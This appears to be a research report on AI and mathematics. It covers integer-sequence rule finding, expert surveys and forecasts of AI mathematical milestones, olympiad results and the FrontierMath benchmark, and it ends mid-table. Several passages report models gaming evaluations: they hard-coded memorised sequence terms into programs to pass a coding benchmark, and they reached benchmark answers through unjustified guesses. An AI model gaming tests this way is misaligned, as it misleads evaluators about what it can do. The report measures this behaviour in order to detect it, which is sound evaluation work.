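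An early full run of Gauthier and Urban's system found programs for 27,987 sequences, according to *Sequencelib* (2026), a project that has translated about 25,000 of them into Lean. The total passed 78,000 in 2023, and by March 2025 it was more than 130,000, or roughly a third of the OEIS. That seems to be the latest count they have published. LODA, a separate project that runs on volunteers' computers, reached 150,000 programs in February 2026, according to *150,000 Programs Milestone Reached* (ckrause, 2026). LODA's programs can call one another, so a short one may depend on a lot of code elsewhere.

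These counts don't amount to a one-in-three success rate on AdamK's test, because the system returns to the same sequences round after round and only has to match the known terms. Gauthier and Urban point out that a program that seems to compute the primes might instead compute pseudoprimes, which are composite numbers that pass a test for being prime. For example, every prime n divides 2^n − 2. A program that lists the numbers above 1 with this property would pass a check on 60 terms, because it gets the first 68 primes right before it outputs 341, which is 11 × 31.

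Gauthier and Urban took 16,197 sequences for which they had both a short program and a fast one. A second self-learning system proved that the two programs always agree for 5,565 of these sequences. The proofs do not show whether either program matches the sequence's official definition.

### Why a short program is usually a better explanation

Step 3 relies on description length, the bit count by which Ganeshan's learner accepted or rejected rules. Gauthier and Urban's shortest program for the triangular numbers is loop(X + Y, X, 0), which starts at 0 and adds 1, then 2, and so on up to n. Their fastest is (X × X + X) div 2, which takes three operations however large n is. Ignoring brackets and commas, the loop has six symbols and the formula has seven. The language has 14 symbols, so each takes log₂ 14, or about 3.8 bits, for a total of about 23 bits for the loop and 27 for the formula.

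The alternative is to list the terms. Each character is one of ten digits or a comma, so it takes about 3.5 bits. Starting from 0, the first three triangular numbers take 17 bits, the first four 24, and the first ten 86. The loop is shorter than the list once the list has four or more terms.

A short rule that fits a long sequence deserves trust because there are so few short rules. An alphabet of 14 symbols gives about 7.5 million six-symbol strings, most of which are not valid programs. There are 10²⁰ possible sequences of ten whole numbers below 100, so the chance that any six-symbol program would reproduce one picked at random is less than one in 10 trillion. With only three numbers, a coincidence would be quite likely.

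Description length is less useful for choosing between two good explanations. The loop is one symbol shorter than the formula only because the language has no symbol for squaring. If it had one, the two would be the same length. A mathematician would probably want both, along with the picture that connects them, in which two copies of the triangle form a rectangle of n by n + 1 dots.

Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, combined description length with a test on unseen terms. His system's best program has to be shorter than the terms it reproduces. A vote among the programs that fit, with shorter programs counting more, also has to predict a block of terms that the search never used. The system passed both tests on 2,383 of 3,914 candidate sequences, or 61%. This is weaker evidence about the OEIS than it looks, because many candidates were duplicates, and the successes covered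 only 606 of the 2,095 distinct sequences. Most candidates also came from cellular automata (simple rules that update a row of cells), and the OEIS sequences were included only as remainders after division by 2, 3, 4, 5 or 7.

One of the automata, Rule 30, produces a column of zeros and ones that looks random, but Silva found a 74.5-bit program that generates its first 500 digits. This is an excellent explanation by description length, though most mathematicians would still wonder what the digits will do in the long run.

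Silva also proved that such programs can be hard to find when a search learns about each candidate only through a score for how many terms it gets right. If several parts of the program must all be correct before the score improves, the search gets no guidance until then. In one family of examples with 30 two-way choices, it needs at least 537 million attempts on average. A solver who looks at the numbers themselves can work out all 30 choices from the first term with a little arithmetic.

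Gauthier and Urban's network also reads the terms before it generates a program, so this lower bound does not apply to it directly. But Silva showed that, under a standard assumption in cryptography, any reasonably fast method, including one that reads the terms, fails on nearly all the sequences in some family, even though each sequence has a short, fast program.

### Writing code from a definition

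In *Benchmarking Large Language Models with Integer Sequence Generation Tasks*, O'Malley, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) gave models a sequence's OEIS name and comments and asked for Python code that computes any requested term. The November 2025 version of the benchmark has 1,000 sequences. Half are among the oldest in the database and half entered it after July 2024. Each half has 250 sequences labeled "easy" by the OEIS and 250 labeled "hard". The code could use only Python's standard library and had to finish within half a second or, in a second set of runs, four seconds.

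A model that has memorized a sequence could paste its terms into the code. O'Malley and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o check every program for stored values, and they gave flagged programs a score of zero. After they showed GPT-4o six graded examples, it agreed with a human judge 95% of the time.

These are the shares of recent sequences on which each model got every tested term right within four seconds:

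| Model | Easy | Hard | Hard sequences flagged for stored values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.8% | 1.2% | 17.6% |
| o3 | 68.4% | 4.4% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 3.2% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 | 56.8% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.8% | 2.0% | 22.0% |

Machines score very low on the hard sequences, and people would too, because "hard" in the OEIS often means that the terms are hard to compute. One of the old hard sequences consists of Ramsey numbers, and mathematicians needed a massive computer search to rule out one possible value for its tenth term. Even someone who understands the definition perfectly can't compute the terms with a Python program limited to four seconds.

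On the easy sequences, GPT-5 did worse than o3, an older model from the same company, and the more expensive GPT-5 Pro scored only 32.8%. GPT-5 Pro seems unlikely to be worse at turning simple definitions into code, so something about the test conditions probably lowered its score.

Comparing results on old and recent sequences gives some idea of contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. GPT-4o got every term right on 48.8% of the old easy sequences but only 28.8% of the recent easy ones. For o3, the drop was much smaller, from 74.6% to 68.4%. Memory may not explain all of the difference, since the oldest entries include many of the simplest and best-known sequences. But stored values were also more common in programs for the old hard sequences. GPT-4o flagged 47.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs for those sequences, compared with 22.0% for the recent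 hard ones, as you would expect if Gemini could recall the terms of famous sequences.

### Stating the rule in words

In *Primender Sequence*, Faiz (2025) avoided contamination by inventing a sequence. It contains every number that is prime or ends in a prime, so 12 belongs because it ends in 2, and 111 because it ends in 11. Faiz gave nine AI models and chatbots the first 100 terms, which run from 2 to 185, and asked for the rule. By his grading, only OpenAI's o3 passed. ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Copilot, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, LLaMA 3.3 and Grok 3 failed.

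Even o3 did not find exactly Faiz's rule, because it considered only endings of one or two digits, while Faiz allowed any length. The two rules first disagree at 1101, which ends in the prime 101 but is not prime itself. The terms o3 received stop at 185, so nobody could have detected the difference from them. Faiz's first program considers endings of up to three digits, so it wrongly leaves out 11009. Under AdamK's protocol, o3 would have received more terms and another attempt.

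The test used only one sequence, and the prompt hinted at the rule by calling the sequence "Primender" and mentioning primes. Faiz also asked the models whether a term that is one more than a prime always comes right after that prime. All but Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly said yes. They could have answered this without finding the rule, just by knowing that the sequence contains all the primes.

Hua, Wong and colleagues (2025) designed *InductionBench* so that the examples determine the answer, which isn't guaranteed for whole-number sequences in general. They used strings of letters, with rules such as "change a to b whenever it follows b". A modest set of examples is provably enough to identify each rule, and each rule has a unique shortest description, so they could check whether a model had found the simplest version as well as a correct one. Even o3-mini, one of the most advanced models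 they tested, struggled with basic cases.

Models also report rules that are not there. In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) showed five terms from each of 724 series to GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview Thinking and Llama 3.3, and asked them to state the rule in one sentence. All five models found the rule in every series with constant steps. For 100 series of random numbers, Ishikawa and colleagues accepted either a rule that fitted or a statement that the series was random. The models succeeded on an average of 27% of these random series, and the best model, o3, succeeded on 52%. Some failed explanations from o3 and o4-mini involved tarot, football players and telephone country codes.

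Part of the problem was the wording of the request, which implied that there was a pattern to find. When Ishikawa and colleagues told the models they could call the series random, the average rose to 78%. o3 reached 94% and o4-mini 97%, while Gemini stayed at about 30%.

AdamK's sequences would all have rules, so series that almost follow a rule matter more. Ishikawa and colleagues took regular series and changed one term by 1, as in 8, 10, 10, 11, 12. Average success fell to about 40%, even though a rule that ignores the changed term clearly doesn't fit the series. The same mistake would lead a solver to call 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 31 "doubling" and miss the actual rule, which gives the maximum number of regions made by joining points on a circle with chords.

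The models could have caught many of these errors by testing each proposed rule against the terms before answering. Ishikawa and colleagues used o3 to grade all the answers, and it rejected 48 of its own 100 explanations of random series. The exact percentages are less reliable because the grader was an AI.

### What a test for 2028 would still have to measure

All the models in the Primender and *Idola Tribus* tests date from mid-2025 or earlier and are several generations old as of December 2026. Nobody appears to have published a 2026 test of current models on sequences newer than their training data. O'Malley and colleagues' benchmark comes closest because it includes recent sequences, but it gave the models the definitions, and current models may well have trained on those entries. O'Malley and colleagues suggest replacing the sequences once or twice a year.

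A fair test would use entries added after the models' training ended, prevent the models from looking sequences up, hold back some terms (as Silva did), and measure how well humans do on the same sequences. None of the studies above tested mathematicians on its sequences.

The existing tests cover part of what AdamK wants. They check whether a rule reproduces the given terms, sometimes whether it predicts new ones, and occasionally whether a model can put it into words. But none of them had mathematicians grade the answers for elegance or relevance, and description length is a crude substitute for their judgement. The tests also don't measure range across mathematics. Belcak and colleagues break down their scores by properties such as "periodic", not by fields such as group theory or geometry.

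Gauthier and Urban's 130,000 programs are probably the best evidence for YES on the 2028 question, because their system found so many rules from the terms alone. The failures in the 2025 tests are weaker evidence for NO, because the models were old and, in the *Idola Tribus* test, had to answer in a single sentence without running code. A current AI agent can propose a rule in words, write a program for it, check the program's output against the terms and try again if it fails. This should help a great deal with finding rules that fit the terms, but not with deciding which of those rules a mathematician would care about.

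## Surveys and long-range predictions made before 2025

People predicted when machines would do mathematics long before AdamK wrote a question about integer sequences. Most of their dates fell between 2026 and 2099, and AI has already reached several of the predicted milestones early. These forecasts are still useful because some forecasters also explained their dates, so we can now check their reasoning as well.

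### Three surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has led three surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, which ran in May and June 2016 and received responses from 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) describes the second, which ran in summer 2022 with almost identical questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third, which ran in October 2023. It expanded from two publication venues to six and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%.

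Three of the milestones were mathematical:

- AI would "routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems that are publishable in top mathematics journals today", and its work would include "generating the theorems to prove".
- AI would "perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition", a notoriously hard contest for North American undergraduates.
- AI would take a list of "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics", which might include the Millennium Prize Problems, and "solve one without more input from humans". Grace's team added this milestone in 2023.

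Respondents estimated when each task would become feasible. Grace's team defined a task as feasible if a leading lab with ample resources could get AI to do it within a year, should the lab want to. A task could therefore be feasible some time before anyone demonstrated it.

No respondent answered every question. In 2016, only 31 people considered the top-journal milestone and 45 the Putnam milestone. By 2023, each task had about 250 estimates. The respondents were experts in AI, and few of them probably knew much about what a top mathematics journal accepts.

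The dates below come from two methods. Grace's team fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the date when the average reached 50%. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the 2016 and 2022 rounds and apparently used the median answer directly.

| Round and method | Respondents | Top-journal theorems | Putnam | Long-unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
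| 2016, averaged curves | 352 | 43 years (about 2059) | 34 years (about 2050) | Not included |
| 2016, middle answer | 352 | 2066 | 2051 | Not included |
| 2022, middle answer | About 740 | 2037 | 2027 | Not included |
| 2023, averaged curves | 2,778 | 22 years (2045) | Within 10 years | 27 years (2050) |

Respondents in 2016 expected these two milestones to take the longest of all 32. They expected AI to prove theorems publishable in top journals less than two years before machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

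### How far the answers moved

Between 2016 and 2022, forecasts for the mathematical milestones moved much earlier, while most others moved later. By Alexander's figures, the forecast for top-journal theorems moved 29 years earlier and the one for the Putnam 24 years earlier, while the typical milestone moved three years later. The 2016 answers probably meant little more than "very far off", and with 31 respondents, a few people changing their minds could shift the median a long way.

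The top-journal dates in the table, 2037 from the 2022 survey and 2045 from the 2023 survey, come from different calculations, so the later date isn't evidence that researchers lost confidence. When Grace and colleagues compared the two rounds using answers to the same version of the question, the estimate for top-journal theorems changed by less than a tenth of a year, with a margin of about seven years either way. The Putnam estimate came about three years closer, which was also well within the uncertainty.

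AI researchers did not move their forecasts for mathematics closer between the two rounds. This is odd, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had appeared in the meantime, and the researchers' date for machines doing every task better than people moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047.

Alexander found other reasons not to rely on the 2022 answers. He found that the 2016 group had guessed too early on six milestones and too late on six, counting those that AI had reached by the time he wrote and those that the group had expected by then. The 2022 group guessed too late on all nine that he counted as reached. They expected AI to be able to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program had already beaten champions in 2019. ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey closed, met five milestones that they had put four to ten years away.

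Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five for a hard task and 50 for a very hard one, and would give the same number whenever they were asked. If so, their predicted date would be right only by coincidence, and would otherwise move later with each new survey. The surveys did not ask respondents to explain their reasoning, so we cannot tell these people from those who had thought about the question.

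### The same question, half the wait

Grace's team wrote each timing question in two forms and gave each respondent only one. In the fixed-probabilities form, people estimated how many years it would be until the chance of success reached 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years form, they estimated the chance of success within, for example, 10, 20 and 50 years. Answers to both forms are points on the same curve of probability over time, so a consistent person's answers should match whichever form they receive.

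In 2023, the forecast date by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task was 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities group and 34 years away in the fixed-years group. Nobody knows which form of the question gives better forecasts, so the researchers weighted both equally.

A simplified calculation shows what this does to the published figure. Suppose everyone in a group holds the same view, and the chance of success in any year, if it hasn't happened yet, is constant. After t years the chance that machines have still not succeeded is 2^(−t/17) in one group and 2^(−t/34) in the other. The averaged curve reaches 50% when

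½ × (2^(−t/17) + 2^(−t/34)) = ½.

Writing x for 2^(−t/34) turns the equation into x² + x = 1, so x is about 0.618 and t is about 23.6 years. This is close to the published forecast of 2047, which was 24 years away. That forecast combines the answers of two groups, which differed by a factor of two because the question was worded differently for each group.

If wording had the same effect on the mathematical milestones, the forecast of 22 years for top-journal theorems could have been roughly 16 or 32 years if the survey had used only one form of the question. A shift of a few years between survey rounds means very little compared with that difference.

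A different change of wording had an even larger effect. Grace's team asked some people when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do so for every *occupation*. The 2023 forecasts were 2047 and 2116. An occupation is presumably made of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain. The second group had first named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, which may have made them more pessimistic. The most common category they named was "Computer and Mathematical", though many were presumably thinking of their own jobs.

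Forecasts also varied with where respondents had studied. In Grace and colleagues' 2016 data, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74 years.

### What happened to the survey dates

The Putnam milestone was reached first. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the best human score was 90. This was about 25 years earlier than the 2016 forecast and close to the 2022 one.

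The next milestone reached was solving a long-unsolved problem. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (Yang-Hui He, 2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, records the September 2026 announcement that AI systems had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. AI has since formalized the proof, and Yang-Hui He expects a committee to take more than a year to confirm the result. Respondents' median forecast for a result like this was 27 years, and the announcement came after three. Under the constant-chance model above, that median still implies about a 7% chance of success in the first three years.

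The milestone for top-journal theorems is harder to score. AI systems proved plenty of results in 2026 that a top journal would want, but the milestone also requires them to come up with the theorems, and most of the famous results settled questions that people had already asked. Respondents had expected this milestone five years before the solution of a long-unsolved problem, presumably because a Millennium problem is harder than a typical paper. They seem to have given little weight to how much more of a mathematician's job a paper involves than solving a known problem does.

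*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by another team, surveyed researchers in late 2019. It also found that forecasts for several near-term milestones had moved earlier, and its forecast for human-level AI was 2060. I would not add its figures to the table, because it reworded many of the questions and wording affected the answers in Grace's surveys.

### Szegedy's chess, Go and theorems

In 2020 Christian Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, made a much bolder forecast. According to Yang-Hui He, Szegedy argued that computers had surpassed people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, so they should surpass people at proving theorems by 2030. Yang-Hui He and his colleagues took this for a joke because it rested on only two data points.

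The joke now looks conservative. By 2024 Szegedy had moved his date for a superhuman AI mathematician from about 2029 to 2026, and thought even 2025 was possible. Whether 2026 was right depends on what "superhuman" means. AI has solved some famous problems before any mathematician did, but nobody has shown that it matches the whole profession across all its work.

Two data points would be a weak basis for a forecast even if the theorem-proving prediction had come true exactly on time. A straight line passes through any two points, so the fit can't show that the line is wrong. The points also depend on the choice of games. Adding poker gives victories in 1997, 2016 and 2019, and gaps of 19 years and three years don't suggest any particular date for the next one.

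A more basic problem is that extrapolating the line from chess to Go to theorems requires a measure of how much harder each is than the last, and no such measure covers all three. The number of possible positions might work for board games (very roughly 10^44 for chess and 10^170 for Go), but there are infinitely many possible proofs. Spacing the three equally assumes that the two steps are the same size, and the predicted date depends on that assumption. A guess of "about ten years" in 2020 would have done just as well.

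Szegedy had a better argument in the same period, and it did not need the games. Asterisk describes his plan for autoformalization, which means having AI translate ordinary written mathematics into a language that a proof checker can read:

1. Train a model to translate written mathematics into formal code, and run the code through the checker.
2. Translate the code back into English and see whether it matches the original.
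3. Use the translations that survive to train a second model, which writes proofs.
4. Let the checker mark those proofs, much as a Go program learns from whether it won.

People could watch whether this mechanism worked. If translation had stalled, they would have had good reason to doubt the 2030 date well in advance, but it did not stall. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used a similar loop to reach silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 Claude finished a Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, a job that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard and his team had expected to take years.

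Even so, the plan only partly describes how AI came to solve open problems. For some of the biggest results of 2026, the AI system reversed the plan's order, writing a proof in ordinary mathematical prose and then translating it into Lean. Yang-Hui He also credits teams of agents that check each other, access to outside software, and much more computation when answering. So Szegedy was right that a checker would give AI a dependable training signal, but translating existing mathematics was less necessary as a first step than he had supposed.

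### Gowers in 2000 and Tao in 2023

In "Rough structure and classification" (2000), under the heading "Will mathematics exist in 2099?", the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers argued that computers would overtake people at proving theorems within the century. Mathematicians would then mostly learn to operate the machines and look for interesting uses for them.

Gowers also described an earlier stage, in which the computer resembles a helpful but slightly exasperating colleague. In an imagined conversation, a mathematician asks whether every sufficiently dense set of whole numbers contains three equally spaced members. The computer says yes, since the spacing could be zero, and the mathematician has to rule out that case before they can make progress. The exchange anticipates misformalization, 20 years before it became a practical problem.

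"Within the century" is a safe forecast because success in any year up to 2099 would fulfil it, but it gives little indication of whether to expect success in 2030 or 2090. Gowers's description of the intermediate stage was more informative, and people who used chatbots for mathematics in 2023 or 2024 would have recognised it. He was less successful at predicting the technology. Asterisk reports that he has since worked on programs with hand-written rules that imitate how mathematicians find proofs, but deep learning reached the open problems first.

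Terence Tao's best-known forecast was for only three years ahead. In "Embracing change and resetting expectations" (2023), an essay for a Microsoft collection, he expected that 2026-level AI, used properly and combined with tools such as proof checkers and internet search, would be "a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research". When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, Tao compared the model to a mediocre but not completely incompetent graduate student, and thought one or two more rounds of improvement might make it competent.

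Tao's 2023 forecast was right about AI's ability and perhaps too modest, since a co-author who contributed some of the 2026 proofs would be the senior partner. Whether AI is "trustworthy" is more doubtful. When OpenAI released 722 papers on open problems in October 2026, mathematicians found that they ranged from work worthy of a Fields Medal to claims that were wrong. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that Jacob Tsimerman uses AI to speed up routine work but checks its output independently. Tao had allowed for the need for checking by including proof checkers among the tools.

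Tao left a lot unspecified, including how much supervision "used properly" permits and how often a trustworthy co-author may be wrong. According to *From Solvers to Research*, he now frames AI's future abilities as hypotheses that specify the task, field, tools, cost, human supervision and standard of success. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) gives a template for such hypotheses: some tools, at some expense, will do some research-level tasks in some fields. A forecaster can make this testable by replacing each "some" with specifics.

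### Urban's wagers

Josef Urban, whose program-finding system was described in the previous section, had specified most of the missing details in 2014. He offered to bet on the share of theorems that automatic provers could prove in Mizar and Flyspeck, two large libraries of computer-checked mathematics, and on how well machines could read textbooks. Thomas Hales's project had built Flyspeck to verify the best way of stacking spheres.

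| Wager | Threshold | Deadline | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic proof, first stage | 60% of the main theorems | 2024 | Reached on Mizar in 2021 |
| Automatic proof, second stage | 80% of the main theorems | 2034 | Not yet due |
| Reading textbooks | Half the main statements in master's-level textbooks, turned into formal statements with the correct meaning | 2039 | Not yet due, but probably within reach |

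The provers stood at about 40% when Urban made the offer, so meeting his two thresholds on schedule would take a steady gain of two percentage points a year. The provers actually gained 20 points in seven years, or nearly three a year. At that pace they would reach 80% in 2028. That date is probably optimistic, because provers get the easy theorems first.

Urban fixed the libraries and the hardware at their 2014 versions, so any gain that counts toward the bet has to come from better methods rather than a faster computer or a larger library full of easy lemmas. This isolates progress in methods unusually well, but it also excludes today's large language models, which would be impractical on a 2014 machine. AI can therefore settle a famous open problem without changing Urban's percentage.

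The textbook wager does not face that obstacle. In January 2026 Urban reported that language models had formalized a large part of James Munkres's standard textbook *Topology*, writing about 130,000 lines in two weeks. This is only one book from a curriculum, and someone would still have to check that a sample of the formal statements have the intended meaning. But Urban's deadline is 2039, and it would be surprising if the work took that long.

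### Which forecasts came with something to check

Urban's method has an advantage over a survey because anyone could rerun the provers in 2017 or 2020 and see whether his prediction was on course. Its weakness is that the percentage measures performance on theorems that people have already stated and proved, so proving 80% of a library does not amount to having 80% of a mathematician's abilities. Szegedy's autoformalization plan aimed at something closer to matching professional mathematicians, and its progress could also be followed from year to year, although he had no success rate from which to calculate 2030. The analogy with chess and Go and the survey medians provided no intermediate results to check before the predicted dates.

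Yang-Hui He wrote in *AI-driven research in pure mathematics and theoretical physics* (2024) that the human theorist would not be out of a job in the foreseeable future. He argued that Lean's library covered too little of mathematics, and that even with a complete library, language models would have to search an enormous space of possible proof strategies. He added that no AI discovery had passed what he called the Birch test, which requires AI to find a result without human help and the result to be precisely stated and interesting enough for experts to work on.

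The first two obstacles were overcome within about two years, and Yang-Hui He now calls that review "grossly outdated". The third has lasted longer than he expected. In 2024 he thought AI was on the verge of passing the Birch test and would generate non-trivial conjectures automatically in the coming years, but in 2026 he reported that no major conjecture raised by AI had passed the test. He had expected machines to become good at asking questions before they became good at answering them, but so far the opposite has happened.

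## Contest gold and benchmark scores

Forecasts about contests and benchmarks are easier to score than long-range predictions, because the answers or marking scheme exist before any AI system sees the questions, and forecasters can soon check a prediction of next year's score. Many of these forecasts concern three tests: the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a set of school-contest problems called MATH, and FrontierMath, which Epoch AI designed to be very hard for AI. On all three, AI improved faster than most forecasters expected.

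### The olympiad and the Grand Challenge

The IMO is the most prestigious mathematics contest for people under 20. Contestants sit two four-and-a-half-hour exams of three problems each and write out full proofs. Each problem is worth 7 points, so the maximum is 42. In 2025, 67 of the 630 contestants won gold, according to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI chatbots claim gold at International Math Olympiad*. The gold threshold depends on how each year's contestants score. It was 29 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025.

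The IMO Grand Challenge was to build an AI system that wins gold. The system had the same time limits as human contestants and got no credit for partial solutions. Developers also had to release it as open source before the first day of the contest, so a company that kept its gold-level system secret would fail the challenge.

### Bets on gold by 2025

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both write about AI risk, had been arguing about how suddenly AI would advance. They looked for disagreements that could be checked soon and found few apart from IMO gold. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold between 2022 and 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Yudkowsky disliked the rule that the AI be open-source, and was forecasting whether the technical ability would exist.

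Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed to keep score in bits. If an event happens, the person who gave it the higher probability gains the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. A gold medal would earn Yudkowsky log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit. Without one, Christiano would earn log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. The amounts are unequal because both men thought gold unlikely, so its absence would have been weak evidence about who understood AI better.

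Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these olympiads. He gave gold a higher chance because a contestant can sometimes win it with four problems out of six, and some types of problem suit machines. A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar contest thought the gap should be much wider. The commenter pointed out that the five easiest problems in 2015 included an equation in whole numbers, a functional equation and two geometry problems that a program could solve by brute calculation. A specialised program might have scored 35 that year without being able to attack the sixth problem, which was in combinatorics. The chance of gold therefore depended partly on which problems the organisers chose.

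Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, two researchers who expected AI to progress slowly, made a broader bet in 2022. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* lists the seven events they named:

- over 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects
- a single training run using either more than 10³⁰ operations or hardware worth $1 billion
- over 90% on MATH, without a calculator
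- over 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark
- gold in the IMO Grand Challenge
- a robot that can load, unload and put away dishes at roughly human speed
- a Tesla that makes fewer than one major driving mistake per 100,000 miles

They offered even odds that no more than one of these would happen by the start of 2026. Both had conceded by the end of 2023, a year and a half before AI reached IMO gold. Barnett wrote that they had not thought carefully about the milestones, and that simply extending past trends would have shown they were likely to lose.

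Traders bet on the Christiano–Yudkowsky disagreement in Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. One early trader bet the price down from 58% to 40%. Comments on Manifold put it between 81% and 85% around the beginning of 2025. By 12 July, days before the contest, it had dropped to 45%, and a week later it was at 93%. The market resolved YES, with Christiano's agreement. It had about 2,900 traders and roughly Ṁ5 million in volume, compared with 12 traders in AdamK's market on integer sequences. Even with that much trading, the price was much further from the correct outcome in July than in January.

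The price may have fallen partly because a trader could reasonably expect a gold-level AI and still worry that it would not count under Christiano's rules. The criteria he had posted required developers to finalize the system before seeing the problems, submit one proof for each problem, and finish each day's paper within four and a half hours. If a company used a lot of computing power and did not say how long its system had run, he would assume it had taken too long.

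### 28 points, then 35, then 42

*The Shape of Math To Come* (Kontorovich, 2025) reports that no AI system could earn a single point at the 2023 IMO. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one short of gold, but they spent two to three days on the problems.

In 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points, exactly the gold threshold. Both systems solved problems 1 to 5 and failed problem 6. The programmer Simon Willison noted that only six of the 630 human contestants got full marks on that problem. The AI score had risen by seven points in a year, while the threshold had risen by six, so both systems would have received silver if the threshold had been one point higher. Christiano's 4% forecast about the hardest problem was more accurate than his forecast about gold.

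The IMO certified only Google DeepMind's gold; OpenAI did not enter the contest and announced its score first, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, written by someone who helped to mark the contest, complains that nobody had agreed formal rules for AI entries. Company representatives walked around the closing party with laptops and asked coordinators to mark solutions on the spot. The normal process uses confidential marking schemes and discussion among several coordinators. The informal marking matters less because both systems' five solutions were complete, but losing one point would have changed the medal.

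GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports that systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, scored 42 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, as did seven of the 666 human contestants. The companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions. Deedy Das, an investor, then gave the problems to four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported full marks for all four.

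Kontorovich predicted in September 2025 that the 2026 contest would be trivially easy for leading AI systems, and that companies might therefore stop entering them. He was right about the difficulty, but some companies still wanted the publicity.

The 2025 golds were less surprising to people who had looked at individual problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* notes that the problems Google's Deep Think model solved were of medium difficulty by olympiad standards. Deep Think had already solved a harder one from that year's US olympiad, so a forecaster who read the solutions in May 2025 would have known more than one who watched the Manifold price in July.

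Christiano explains his own error similarly. He at first thought gold by 2025 was totally out of reach, then raised his estimate to 8% after reading past problems and medal thresholds. He thinks people tend to overestimate how hard tasks in their own field are for machines. He did not blame the whole miss on that bias, because he said public progress since his forecast had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

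### The MATH forecasts

About six months before Christiano published his 8% forecast, professional forecasters made a similar mistake on MATH, a collection of 12,500 problems from US school contests. Each problem has a short final answer, so a program can mark the answer. In 2021 the best published score was 6.9%.

In the summer of 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a company that pays people for accuracy. The forecasters expected a best score of about 13% by June 2022 and about 50% by June 2025. On June 30, 2022, Google announced that its Minerva model had scored 50%, three years earlier than forecast.

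Their starting point was misleading. The 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2, a small model that was already two years old, so it mostly reflected how little anyone had tried. Many of the problems were also easier than their reputation suggested. Barnett read the dataset only after making his bet, and found that a large share of the problems were routine calculations. By late 2024, MATH was so easy for leading models that their scores no longer distinguished them.

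### How FrontierMath works

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024 to replace tests like MATH. More than 60 mathematicians wrote original problems and kept them unpublished. There were 300 at first, in three tiers:

- **Tier 1** is about as hard as a difficult undergraduate course or an olympiad, but the problems can require more advanced tools.
- **Tier 2** is at the level of an advanced graduate student.
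- **Tier 3** is close to the exploratory research that people do early in a PhD.

Epoch AI added 50 harder problems as Tier 4 in July 2025. Most of the problem writers were professors or postdocs, who each spent a few weeks on a small research project and condensed the result into one question. Yang-Hui He, one of the writers, says a suitable problem was one a mathematician might work on or give to an advanced postdoc.

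Every answer must be something a computer can check, such as an exact whole number. Yang-Hui He says that Tier 4 answers needed at least about 20 digits, and one public example has an answer of about 70 digits. This makes a lucky guess practically impossible. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) explains that the model can write and run Python programs while it works, and can use up to a million tokens (pieces of text) per problem. It then submits a short program that returns the answer, and gets either one point or none.

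The score doesn't depend on how the model found the answer. A model can fit a polynomial to a few small cases, as a solver could with the chord sequence, and get full credit without proving that the formula works. Something similar happened on Tier 4. When it launched, models had solved only three of its problems in total, and they did so by making correct assumptions without justifying them.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see many of the problems that its own models are tested on. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and solutions to 237 of them, as well as 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4 and their solutions. Epoch AI held out the rest to check whether OpenAI's models did better on material the company had seen.

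| Model | Problem set | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
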